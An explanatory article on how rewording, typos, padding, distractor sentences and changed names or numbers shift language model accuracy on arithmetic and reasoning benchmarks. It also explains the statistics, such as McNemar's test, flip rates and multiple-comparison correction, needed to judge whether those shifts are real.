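# How prompt wording and added detail change language model answers on reasoning questions, and how to vary detail systematically

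## What changes when a question is given more detail?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers estimate how well these models reason by testing them on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and calculating the share they answer correctly. This method assumes that a model that answers a question correctly would still do so if the question named a different person, included an extra sentence or stated the same facts in other words. That is often true, but when it isn't, the scores partly depend on choices the benchmark's writers may have made without much thought, such as naming a character Marta. The problem also affects everyday use, because users phrase their questions in many different ways and add unnecessary details.

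### One item in six versions

The following small problem serves as the running example.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare | A baker bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls each and sells 71 rolls. How many rolls are left? |
| Named person | A baker named Marta bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls each and sells 71 rolls. How many rolls are left? |
| Named country | A baker in Kenya bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls each and sells 71 rolls. How many rolls are left? |
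| Extra sentence, no number | A baker bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls each and sells 71 rolls. On one tray, some rolls are slightly smaller than the others. How many rolls are left? |
| Extra sentence with a number | A baker bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls each and sells 71 rolls. On one tray, 5 rolls are slightly smaller than the others. How many rolls are left? |
| Reworded | After baking 12 trays with 8 rolls on each, a baker sells 71 rolls. How many rolls remain? |

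The correct answer is 25 every time (12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 71 = 25). An *item* is one question with one correct answer, so the table shows one item in six versions. *Wording* means the words, order and format that express a given content. The last row is a *paraphrase* because it changes only the wording. Marta, Kenya and the smaller rolls are *incidental detail*, which changes what the question mentions but not the correct answer. A *distractor* is incidental detail that looks relevant but isn't needed. The 5 smaller rolls are a distractor because a careless solver may subtract them and answer 20. A sentence about the color of the bakery's door would be incidental detail but hardly a distractor.

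*Useful detail* is information or instruction that helps to reach the correct answer. Adding "The baker made 96 rolls in all" would save the solver a multiplication. Useful detail can be hard to distinguish from incidental detail. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of rewritten arithmetic problems, discusses an item in which the solver must work out how much Watson made in April. He works 10 hours a day, five days a week, for $10 an hour and a weekly bonus of $300. April has 30 days, so a reader could reasonably be unsure how many weeks to count. One rewritten version mentions "the 4 weeks of the month", which removes the ambiguity, and models did better on it than on the original. The new information probably caused the improvement, so classifying this version as a paraphrase would attribute the improvement to the change in wording instead.

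Swapping Marta for Amina, or Kenya for Norway, is a substitution, which replaces one word with another of the same kind and keeps the sentence's length and structure. Inserting the sentence about the smaller rolls is an addition, which always changes length and wording as well as content. It lengthens the text by about 60%, from 18 words to 29, and moves the question further from the figures it depends on. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the smaller rolls, the added length or the interruption. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment, and applies the term even to one-word swaps. The two versions with the extra sentence differ only in "some" and "5", so comparing them shows the number's effect much more clearly than comparing either with the bare version.

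### GSM8K and templates

Much of the research uses questions very like the baker's. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, who get 6 each. Every answer is a single number, so a program can mark it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues avoided problems that differ only in superficial details, because they wanted a high score to reflect more than familiarity with a pattern.

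GSM8K was once hard for language models. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their training runs that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the test problems with ordinary fine-tuning. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that leading models solved about 95% by early 2025. They also judged about 5% of GSM8K to be faulty, whereas its creators had estimated less than 2%. One faulty item begins with ten stalls of cows and later distributes new cows among "the twenty stalls". A change of answer between two versions of such an item means very little, because the item has no correct answer. High accuracy also makes comparisons lopsided, because when a model already solves 95% of the items, an added detail can lower its accuracy far more than it can raise it.

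Padding also affects some models more than others. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, padding the prompt substantially hurt Qwen-32B's performance, while Llama-3.3-70B stayed comparatively stable and even improved under some other changes. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on which version of the questions a benchmark uses.

Researchers study such changes in bulk by turning items into templates with slots. The baker's template could read "A baker named NAME bakes *x* trays of *y* rolls each and sells *z* rolls", with the answer *xy* − *z* and the condition that *z* not exceed *xy*. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built 100 templates from GSM8K test items and generated 50 versions of each. They used a program to check that the original values satisfied each template's conditions and reproduced the original answer, then checked ten random versions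 per template by hand. After the experiments, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. The models they tested are now outdated, but the method is still widely used because it lets an experimenter vary the names alone, the numbers alone, or both.

They also wrote versions with a statement that doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The detail about smaller rolls in the running example is modeled on this one.

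### What has to stay fixed

A comparison of two versions of a question is fair only if the correct answer, the steps needed, the numbers and the answer format stay the same, and any of these can change without anyone noticing.

Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges for GSM-Symbolic close to those of the original problems, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the integers in the generated questions were systematically larger. Larger numbers have more digits and make the arithmetic harder, so a drop in accuracy may not come from the new versions being unfamiliar. When Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the models, only 8 showed a statistically significant change between original and generated questions, and the difference in number size accounted for half of those changes. A test of how changing a name affects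 accuracy should therefore keep the original numbers.

The steps needed to solve a question can change even when the answer stays the same. Singh and colleagues compare a shopper who spends all but $11 of $1,100 with one who ends up with 1% of her money as change. The second version requires an extra calculation and was often harder for models. It also gives the prices in cents where the first uses dollars, and Singh and colleagues identify mixing the two units as a separate cause of errors. An experimenter who treated the two versions as paraphrases would mistake the effect of added difficulty for sensitivity to wording.

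The answer format can matter because the marking program has to find the final number in whatever the model writes. Singh and colleagues noticed that simple rule-based programs sometimes miss valid answers, and added a language model as a second marker. If one version of the baker's question asked for a bare number and another for a full sentence, some of the apparent errors might be marking errors.

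Automatic checks catch part of this. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a language model write altered versions of the 100 items behind GSM-Symbolic. A program then checked that the quantities had survived, and for most kinds of change a language model checked that the new text still implied the old one and that any inserted material really was unnecessary. Of 5,673 candidates, 1,200 failed. More than a fifth is a high rate of rejection for such simple problems, and a good reason not to trust machine-written versions unread. (Since language models did some of the checking, a few bad versions may have passed as well.)

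Golsefid also kept paraphrases, irrelevant sentences and general padding in separate groups, which a single overall score would have merged. On the unaltered items, gemini-2.5-flash scored 94% and gpt-4o-mini scored 89%. With irrelevant sentences added, they scored 95% and 68%, respectively, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered versions.

### Counting gains and losses

The natural way to measure the effect of a detail is a paired comparison, in which the same model answers the same items with and without it. In a hypothetical test, a model might answer 200 items as originally written and again with a sentence containing a number added to each.

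| | Correct with the sentence | Wrong with the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct in the bare version** | 150 | 24 (lost) | 174 |
| **Wrong in the bare version** | 10 (gained) | 16 | 26 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

With the added sentence, accuracy falls from 87% to 80%. Of the 200 items, 10 change from wrong to correct (gained) and 24 from correct to wrong (lost), so the difference is (gained − lost) / N = (10 − 24) / 200, or −7 percentage points. In all, 34 items (17%) change, but the net drop is 7 points because the gains offset 10 of the losses.

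A *flip* is any change in the model's answer between two versions, and the *flip rate* is the share of items on which the answer flips. The flip rate can exceed 17% here because it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. If the model gave two different wrong numbers on 6 of the 16 items it never solved, the flip rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Yang and colleagues also count every change of answer, but *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) counts only changes between correct and wrong, which gives a lower flip rate for the same answers.

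Some flips would occur even without an edit. *Sampling noise* is the variation in a model's answers across runs of the same prompt. Most systems pick each next word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Even at temperature zero, some variation remains because computers round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice on about 25,000 questions with the same command. Accuracy changed by only 0.02 points, but 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the hardware or serving software, which in theory should not affect the results, raised the flip rate to as much as 2.8%. A 2% flip rate after adding Marta's name would therefore be weak evidence that the name affected the answers.

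The choice of questions is another source of chance variation in scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates it from sampling noise. Even a model that always gave the same reply to a given question would score differently on another 200 questions of the same kind.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, asks whether the gains and losses are more unequal than chance would make them:

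z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

If the extra sentence has no overall effect on accuracy, each item that changes is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. Counting a gain as +1 and a loss as −1, the sum over *n* such items has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √*n*, so z is the observed imbalance measured in standard deviations. By chance alone, z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, which is the customary threshold for statistical significance. In the example, z = −14 / √34 ≈ −2.40, and an imbalance at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If the model had instead gained 24 items and lost 38, accuracy would have fallen by the same 7 points, but z would be only −1.78. A given difference in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a real effect when more answers change in both directions.

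The formula leaves out the 166 items that stayed correct or stayed wrong, which gives pairing its strength. If the bare version and the version with the extra sentence had used different sets of 200 items, the same 87% and 80% would give a z of about −1.89, short of the threshold, because one set might have been harder. Wang compares using different sets to judging two students by exams from different years.

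The z formula becomes unreliable when few items change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which 7 of 21 children changed in one direction and 1 in the other. The z formula gives a probability of 3.4%, while an exact calculation from the coin-toss model gives 7.0%. They show that the exact version is too cautious and recommend a compromise, the mid-p test. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided figure, which gives 3.9% here. The mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they computed.

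All these versions of the test assume that each item contributes one independent pair. But putting ten different countries into each item produces 2,000 pairs from only 200 items, and an item with awkward arithmetic is likely to stay awkward whichever country it names. Długosz and colleagues handled the same problem in GSM-Symbolic by resampling whole templates, each with all its versions, instead of single questions.

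## How much do answers change when only the wording changes?

For most recently tested models, a fluent rewording of a question rarely lowers accuracy by more than about one point. Typos, stray spaces and quotation marks often lower it by several points and occasionally by more than twenty. Part of that drop occurs because grading programs fail to find the answer in an oddly formatted reply.

### Fifteen ways to alter a question

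The main evidence is the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, by researchers at Meta and their colleagues. They altered questions from existing benchmarks in fifteen ways, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Edits | The baker's question after one such edit |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level noise | Typos; deleted stopwords (short words such as "of" and "the"); split words; merged words; runs of extra spaces; spaces around punctuation | A bakre bakes 12 tryas of 8 rolls eahc and slels 71 rolls. How mnay rolls are lfet? |
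| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | """""A baker bakes 12 trays … are left?""""" |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement | This matters a great deal to me. A baker bakes 12 trays … |
| Paraphrase | Different words, different sentence structure or a free rewrite | After baking 12 trays with 8 rolls on each, a baker sells 71 rolls. … |

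Only some of these edits change the wording alone. A persona or an emotional appeal adds incidental detail, and an explanatory restatement might add useful detail. The edits also differ in severity. The typo program alters each word with probability one half, which is far worse than most people's typing, while the paraphrases are fluent text written by GPT-4o.

*Brittlebench* defines an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the text still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 applied this test to 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level edits and rejected five. Three experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The failed edits damaged small but important words, for example by splitting "greater than" or dropping "of" between two quantities. Annotators also rated the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about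 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

Tran (2026) tested something different in *perturber*, a software library for such edits, by having a language model judge whether the original and altered texts meant the same. All the padded texts passed, but only 74% of those with word-level noise did. The two projects used different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't necessarily conflict. A garbled sentence can be hard to read even when the answer is still recoverable, and people would probably make more mistakes on it too.

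### What each kind of edit costs

The main experiments used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics) and LogiQA (logic). The table shows each model's accuracy on the unaltered questions and how many percentage points it fell under the most damaging edit in each group. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

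| Model | Unaltered accuracy (%) | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
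| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos alone lowered every model's score by between 4.3 and 9.3 points. The worst paraphrase lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by no more than 1.2 points, and both Llama 3.1 models did slightly better on all three kinds of paraphrase than on the originals. Claude Opus 4.5's largest drop came from runs of extra spaces, which don't change any letters. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be less affected.

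GPT-5 is the exception, losing between 4.6 and 5.7 points on every kind of paraphrase. Its losses were not specific to paraphrase, since it also lost at least 3.5 points under every other edit except padding. With spaces added around punctuation, it lost 3.7 points, while six of the other seven models lost 0.3 or less. The size of the paraphrase drop also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the drop ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. They ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, which allows very little reasoning before the answer, so the result may not hold if the model has more time to think.

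Taking the worst edit in each group overstates the typical effect, especially for word-level noise, which has six edits while the other groups have three. On average, the six word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 3.2 points, half the figure in the table. The three paraphrases lowered it by an average of only 0.1 points, so word-level noise still had a clearly larger effect than paraphrasing.

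The small drops may understate the effect of wording, though, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. *Brittlebench* acknowledges that a model may standardise a question's language when rewriting it, which may make the text easier for other models. The drops show that most of these models can handle GPT-4o's rewording, but not that they can handle the many ways people phrase questions. The same bias would affect any experiment that used such paraphrases as a control for added detail.

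Combining two edits can lower accuracy much more than either edit alone. Some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by about 45 points, and the result depended on which edit came first.

### Hard questions and unstable answers

A model can score 75% because it always solves the same three quarters of the items, or because its success on many items depends on the wording. *Brittlebench* separates these cases by splitting the variance of the results in two. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let E stand for an average:

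Var(Y) = Var<sub>items</sub>(E<sub>wordings</sub>[Y]) + E<sub>items</sub>(Var<sub>wordings</sub>[Y])

The first term measures how much the model's average success across wordings differs from item to item, which reflects how hard the items are for that model. The second measures how much success varies between wordings of the same item. If a model solves an item under a fraction *p* of its wordings, the variance within that item is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the wording makes no difference and largest, at 1/4, when the model succeeds on half the wordings. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

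Suppose a model solves one item in every wording, fails another in every wording and solves a third in half of them. The item averages are 1, 0 and 1/2, with a variance of 1/6. The variances within items are 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 1/12. The total variance is 1/4, so wording accounts for a third of it. If the model always solved the second item too, wording's share would rise to 60% because the items would differ less in difficulty, even though answers to the third item would be as unstable as before. A high brittleness score can therefore result from an easier benchmark as well as a more erratic model.

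Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. For a model with 75% average accuracy, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. If wording accounts for half of that, two randomly chosen wordings of an item would differ in correctness about 19% of the time, so a share of one half doesn't mean that half the answers depend on the wording.

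Wording accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty mattered more on the other four benchmarks. *Brittlebench* attributes this to saturation, meaning that many models score similarly on those two benchmarks. That is plausible for MMLU. But GPQA's questions are graduate-level, and a model that has to guess will also give unstable answers, so guessing may be a better explanation there.

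The second term also includes sampling noise because the researchers ran each prompt only once, so they treat the term as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Kübler and colleagues found that answers rarely flipped between identical runs, which suggests that noise is a small part of a 19% disagreement when a model runs at temperature zero. Noise could be much larger at other settings. The score also depends on the list of edits, because harsher edits would raise it for every model.

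A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Any swap counts as a change, even one between two nearly tied models, so this doesn't mean most comparisons are worthless. Line breaks and quotation marks around the prompt changed the rankings most, with average correlations between the old and new rankings of 0.63 and 0.67, where 1 means no change. The correlation for spaces around punctuation was 0.91.

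### How much of the effect comes from marking?

Earlier studies reported large effects of this kind. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as capital letters, separators and the labels on answer options. Over ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions instead, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 paraphrases. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%.

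Both studies scored answers rigidly. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities a model assigned to the permitted answers, not its written answers. For tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods create much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. When they compared option probabilities, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another language model judged whether the written replies matched the correct answer.

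This comparison changes how the model answers as well as how its answers are marked, because choosing the most probable option is different from writing a reply. Scores also became more stable for older models. The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14 points to 1.8, so the greater stability isn't just a result of progress since the earlier studies. The marker doesn't always need to be a language model, since on the MATH benchmark a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

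Average accuracy can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Correctness was the same under every template on 73% of the questions, which they present as evidence of robustness. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. On GPQA this figure was 48%. Because people marked the answers, errors by a marking program can't explain these changes. Two templates chosen at random would disagree less often than these figures suggest, because twelve templates give an answer more chances to change.

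*Brittlebench* marks written answers instead of comparing option probabilities, but its marking is still fairly rigid. Models may reason freely, but they must put a letter inside a special tag, and the program reads only that tag. Some results suggest that the program often found no readable answer there. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included solved examples and had quotation marks around it, well below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options. A confused model that still chose a letter would have done better.

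The same suspicion applies to the GSM8K results for Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B mentioned earlier. Their scores on the unaltered questions, 65% and 54%, were already low for grade-school arithmetic. Padding lowered Qwen-32B's score to 20%, while augmentation raised Llama-3.3-70B's to 66%. *Brittlebench* interprets the fall as unstable reasoning. But a persona or an emotional appeal is unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic by 12 points, and a change in how the models presented their answers would explain both the fall and the rise.

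A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 left out questions with unreadable answers, so it gives a rough test of how much marking contributes to the loss. In that analysis, typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. In the main results, the same three edits lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average, from a starting accuracy of 78.6%. The comparison is loose because larger benchmarks count for more in the separate analysis, but it suggests that marking accounts for some of the loss from word-level noise and that a real effect of a few points remains. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

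Hua and colleagues' findings can't explain that remainder, because their templates never corrupted the question itself. Their argument applies best to padding and format changes, where the evidence of unreadable answers is also strongest.

Some formatting errors do make an answer wrong, however. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level noise cut Qwen-32B's score from 37% to 1%, largely because models copied the noise into their programs. A variable name that becomes "numbe r" stops the code from running, even if the method is right. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, tested five models on reasoning tasks, using three types of question, and found that there, too, accuracy in the reasoning steps didn't necessarily go with choosing the correct final answer.

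### Wording that pushes answers in one direction

Typos make answers worse without favouring any particular answer, but some wordings do favour one. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems that each describe two people's spending, time or other quantities. The model had to state whether Person B's total was more than, less than or equal to Person A's. Each problem came with 14 prompts, some neutral and others with an added question or statement containing "more", "less" or "equal" at the beginning or end.

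Their measure, directional error, is the share of opportunities for a particular mistake that a model takes:

DirErr(y) = (items on which the model wrongly answers y) / (items for which y is wrong)

"More" was the wrong answer to 213 of the 300 problems. GPT-4o-mini chose it on 148 of those (a directional error of 69%) when the problem ended with a neutral prompt, on 204 when it ended with a statement containing "more", and on 1 when the closing statement contained "less". The table compares this model with Claude Sonnet 3.7 when both give one-word answers.

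| Word in the added statement | GPT-4o-mini: wrongly "more" | GPT-4o-mini: wrongly "less" | Sonnet 3.7: wrongly "more" | Sonnet 3.7: wrongly "less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 69% | 27% | 46% | 12% |
| "more" | 96% | 4% | 25% | 46% |
| "less" | 0.5% | 98% | 58% | 20% |

GPT-4o-mini almost always repeated the word in the statement. Sonnet 3.7's answers mostly shifted the other way, possibly because the statement and the answer describe different people. In the example from Shafiei and colleagues, the added statement begins "Person A often spends more", but the answer has to describe Person B. If Person A spends more, Person B spends less, so a model that treated the statement as true would shift the same way Sonnet did. The statement also adds information about someone's habits, even if it is irrelevant to the sum, so this experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of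 wording.

When the models reasoned step by step in free text, most directional error rates fell below 30%. Some of the errors that remained in a more structured format were only labelling errors. A model might correctly work out that Person B spent more, write that Person A spent less than Person B, and then give "less" as its answer. Both models are now old, and the largest effects come from one-word answers, so these effects are a poor guide to how models behave when they reason before answering.

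Newer models show strong directional effects too, at least when they answer immediately. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short prompts about what is possible, probable or certain. In one, the models read that Savir will probably attend a party and then had to answer whether it is true that he might attend. The researchers turned reasoning off or down wherever they could and ran each prompt once at temperature zero.

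Average accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.4% across five wordings without a negation, including "Is it true that", "Is it correct that" and "Does it follow that". It varied far more across negated questions, averaging 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" but 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of Yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

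Sonnet scored 17.5% on yes-or-no questions, far worse than guessing, so it must have been interpreting the questions in a consistent way that the answer key counts as wrong. In ordinary English, a person who thinks Savir might be at the party would often answer yes to "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity, which means the 64-point gap they found for one model, Gemma 4 12B, measures how models interpret an ambiguous phrase. The four-point spread among the questions without a negation is a better estimate of the average effect of harmless rewording.

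The same caution applies to another comparison by Hasan and colleagues. If Savir will probably attend and Ashwin will probably attend, it doesn't follow that both probably will. Models rejected this inference 52% of the time when it concerned two people at one party, but only 39% of the time when it concerned one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Sonnet 4.6's rejection rate fell from 96% to 56%, and Qwen3 14B's from 100% to 4%, while Opus 4.7's stayed near 100%. Someone who gives a presentation at an event normally attends it, so if the presentation is probable, both are probable, though Hasan and colleagues treat the two versions as the same logic in different words. A model that accepted the second version may have been using this knowledge, which the answer key doesn't account for.

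## Do different names or countries change accuracy on the same problem?

Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem usually changes a model's average accuracy by less than two percentage points, and sometimes raises it. Changing the numbers lowers accuracy much more, but it also changes the calculations. In the largest test that adapted problems to other countries, accuracy fell by about two points on average, but so many words changed at once that culture may not be the cause.

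### Names, numbers or both

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 original questions, with different names and numbers. The versions formed 50 tests of the same 100 problems. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1% on these tests, with more than 12 points between its best and worst scores, and scored 87% on the original questions. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was towards the upper end of the scores on the new tests. One possible reason is that some of the original questions were in the models' training data.

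Mirzadeh and colleagues then changed the names alone (of people, places, foods and currencies), the numbers alone, or both. With new names, accuracy stayed close to the original score. It fell when the numbers changed and tended to fall further when both did, and the scores varied more. They were troubled that new names made any difference, since they wouldn't expect this of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. They concluded that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

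Answers vary between versions of a problem, and average accuracy falls, but these are separate findings. The evidence for the first is good, though the 12-point gap is a poor way to show it. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 13.5 points for Gemma2-9B, whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The standard deviation is more informative. Every test contains the same 100 problems, so a model that always solved some and always failed the rest would get the same score each time. As with the brittleness score, a problem that the model solves in a fraction *p* of its versions adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. For Gemma2-9B these terms sum to 3.0<sup>2</sup>, or about 9, an average of 0.09 per problem. The chance that the model would solve one of two random versions of a problem and fail the other is twice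 that average, or about 18%. That is high for grade-school arithmetic, although the figure reflects new numbers as well as new names.

The evidence for a fall in accuracy was weaker. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to compare the average of the 50 new scores with the original score of 87%, which the test treats as exact. The average has a standard error of only 0.42 points (3.0/√50), so a gap of less than one point would count as significant. But the 87% comes from a single version of each problem. If the originals are just one more version, their score will vary as much as the others, and only a gap of about six points would be surprising. Gemma2-9B's gap of 7.9 points exceeds that. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o-mini would have needed a gap of about four points, and its gap was 3.3.

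Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov raised a similar objection in 2025 and found that the results weren't significant under a two-sample test. In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that this follows from their critics' assumptions but rejected the assumptions. They argued that a true reasoner that solves the original problem should solve every renamed version, and Gemma2-9B didn't. This is a good argument for counting how often renaming changes whether a model's answer is correct, instead of comparing averages. It doesn't support the claim that accuracy falls, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people who understand a problem also make occasional slips.

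### What a re-run did to the result

Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 open-weight models, each with at most 27 billion parameters. Their analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between templates. The table shows the eight models with a significant change.

| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on generated versions (%) | p-value | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for number size |
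|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | below 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
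| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An odds ratio of 0.50 means a generated version halves those odds.

Testing 20 models at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average even if the generated questions made no difference. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. Phi-3.5-mini's p-value rises from 0.013 to about 0.25, and only phi-2's result remains significant. The data are therefore too weak to support a list of affected models, let alone a conclusion about language models in general.

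They don't show that the other models were unaffected, either. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the generated versions, and the average drop was 5.3 points. A hundred templates are too few to detect drops of that size reliably. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, for example, dropped 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Still, the 19 drops aren't independent pieces of evidence, because every model answered the same questions. If the generated questions were slightly harder than the originals, all the models would tend to do worse.

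Larger numbers would have that effect. To measure them, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the integers written as digits in a question:

γ = Σ log<sub>10</sub>(*n*)

For the baker's 12 trays, 8 rolls and 71 sold, γ is 1.08 + 0.90 + 1.85 = 3.83. Multiplying all three numbers by ten would add one digit to each and raise γ by 3. For phi-2, each extra unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so this change would cut the odds by more than half. Larger numbers were associated with significantly lower accuracy for four of the eight models.

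Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and dismissed it because models handle numbers of this size well. When they extracted the equations from Gemma2-9B's answers, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Even this small difference adds up, because each problem needs several calculations. If a problem needs four and errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right would be 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. That 2.3-point difference would account for most of the 3.4 points that this model (the instruction-tuned gemma-2-9b-it) lost in the re-run.

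After the adjustment for number size, the drop was no longer significant for Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it. Number size accounts for half of the significant changes only in the loose sense that these four lost significance. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, which suggests that larger numbers explained much of its drop. Gemma-2b's moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, but its drop was already close to the significance threshold, so a small change was enough to make it non-significant.

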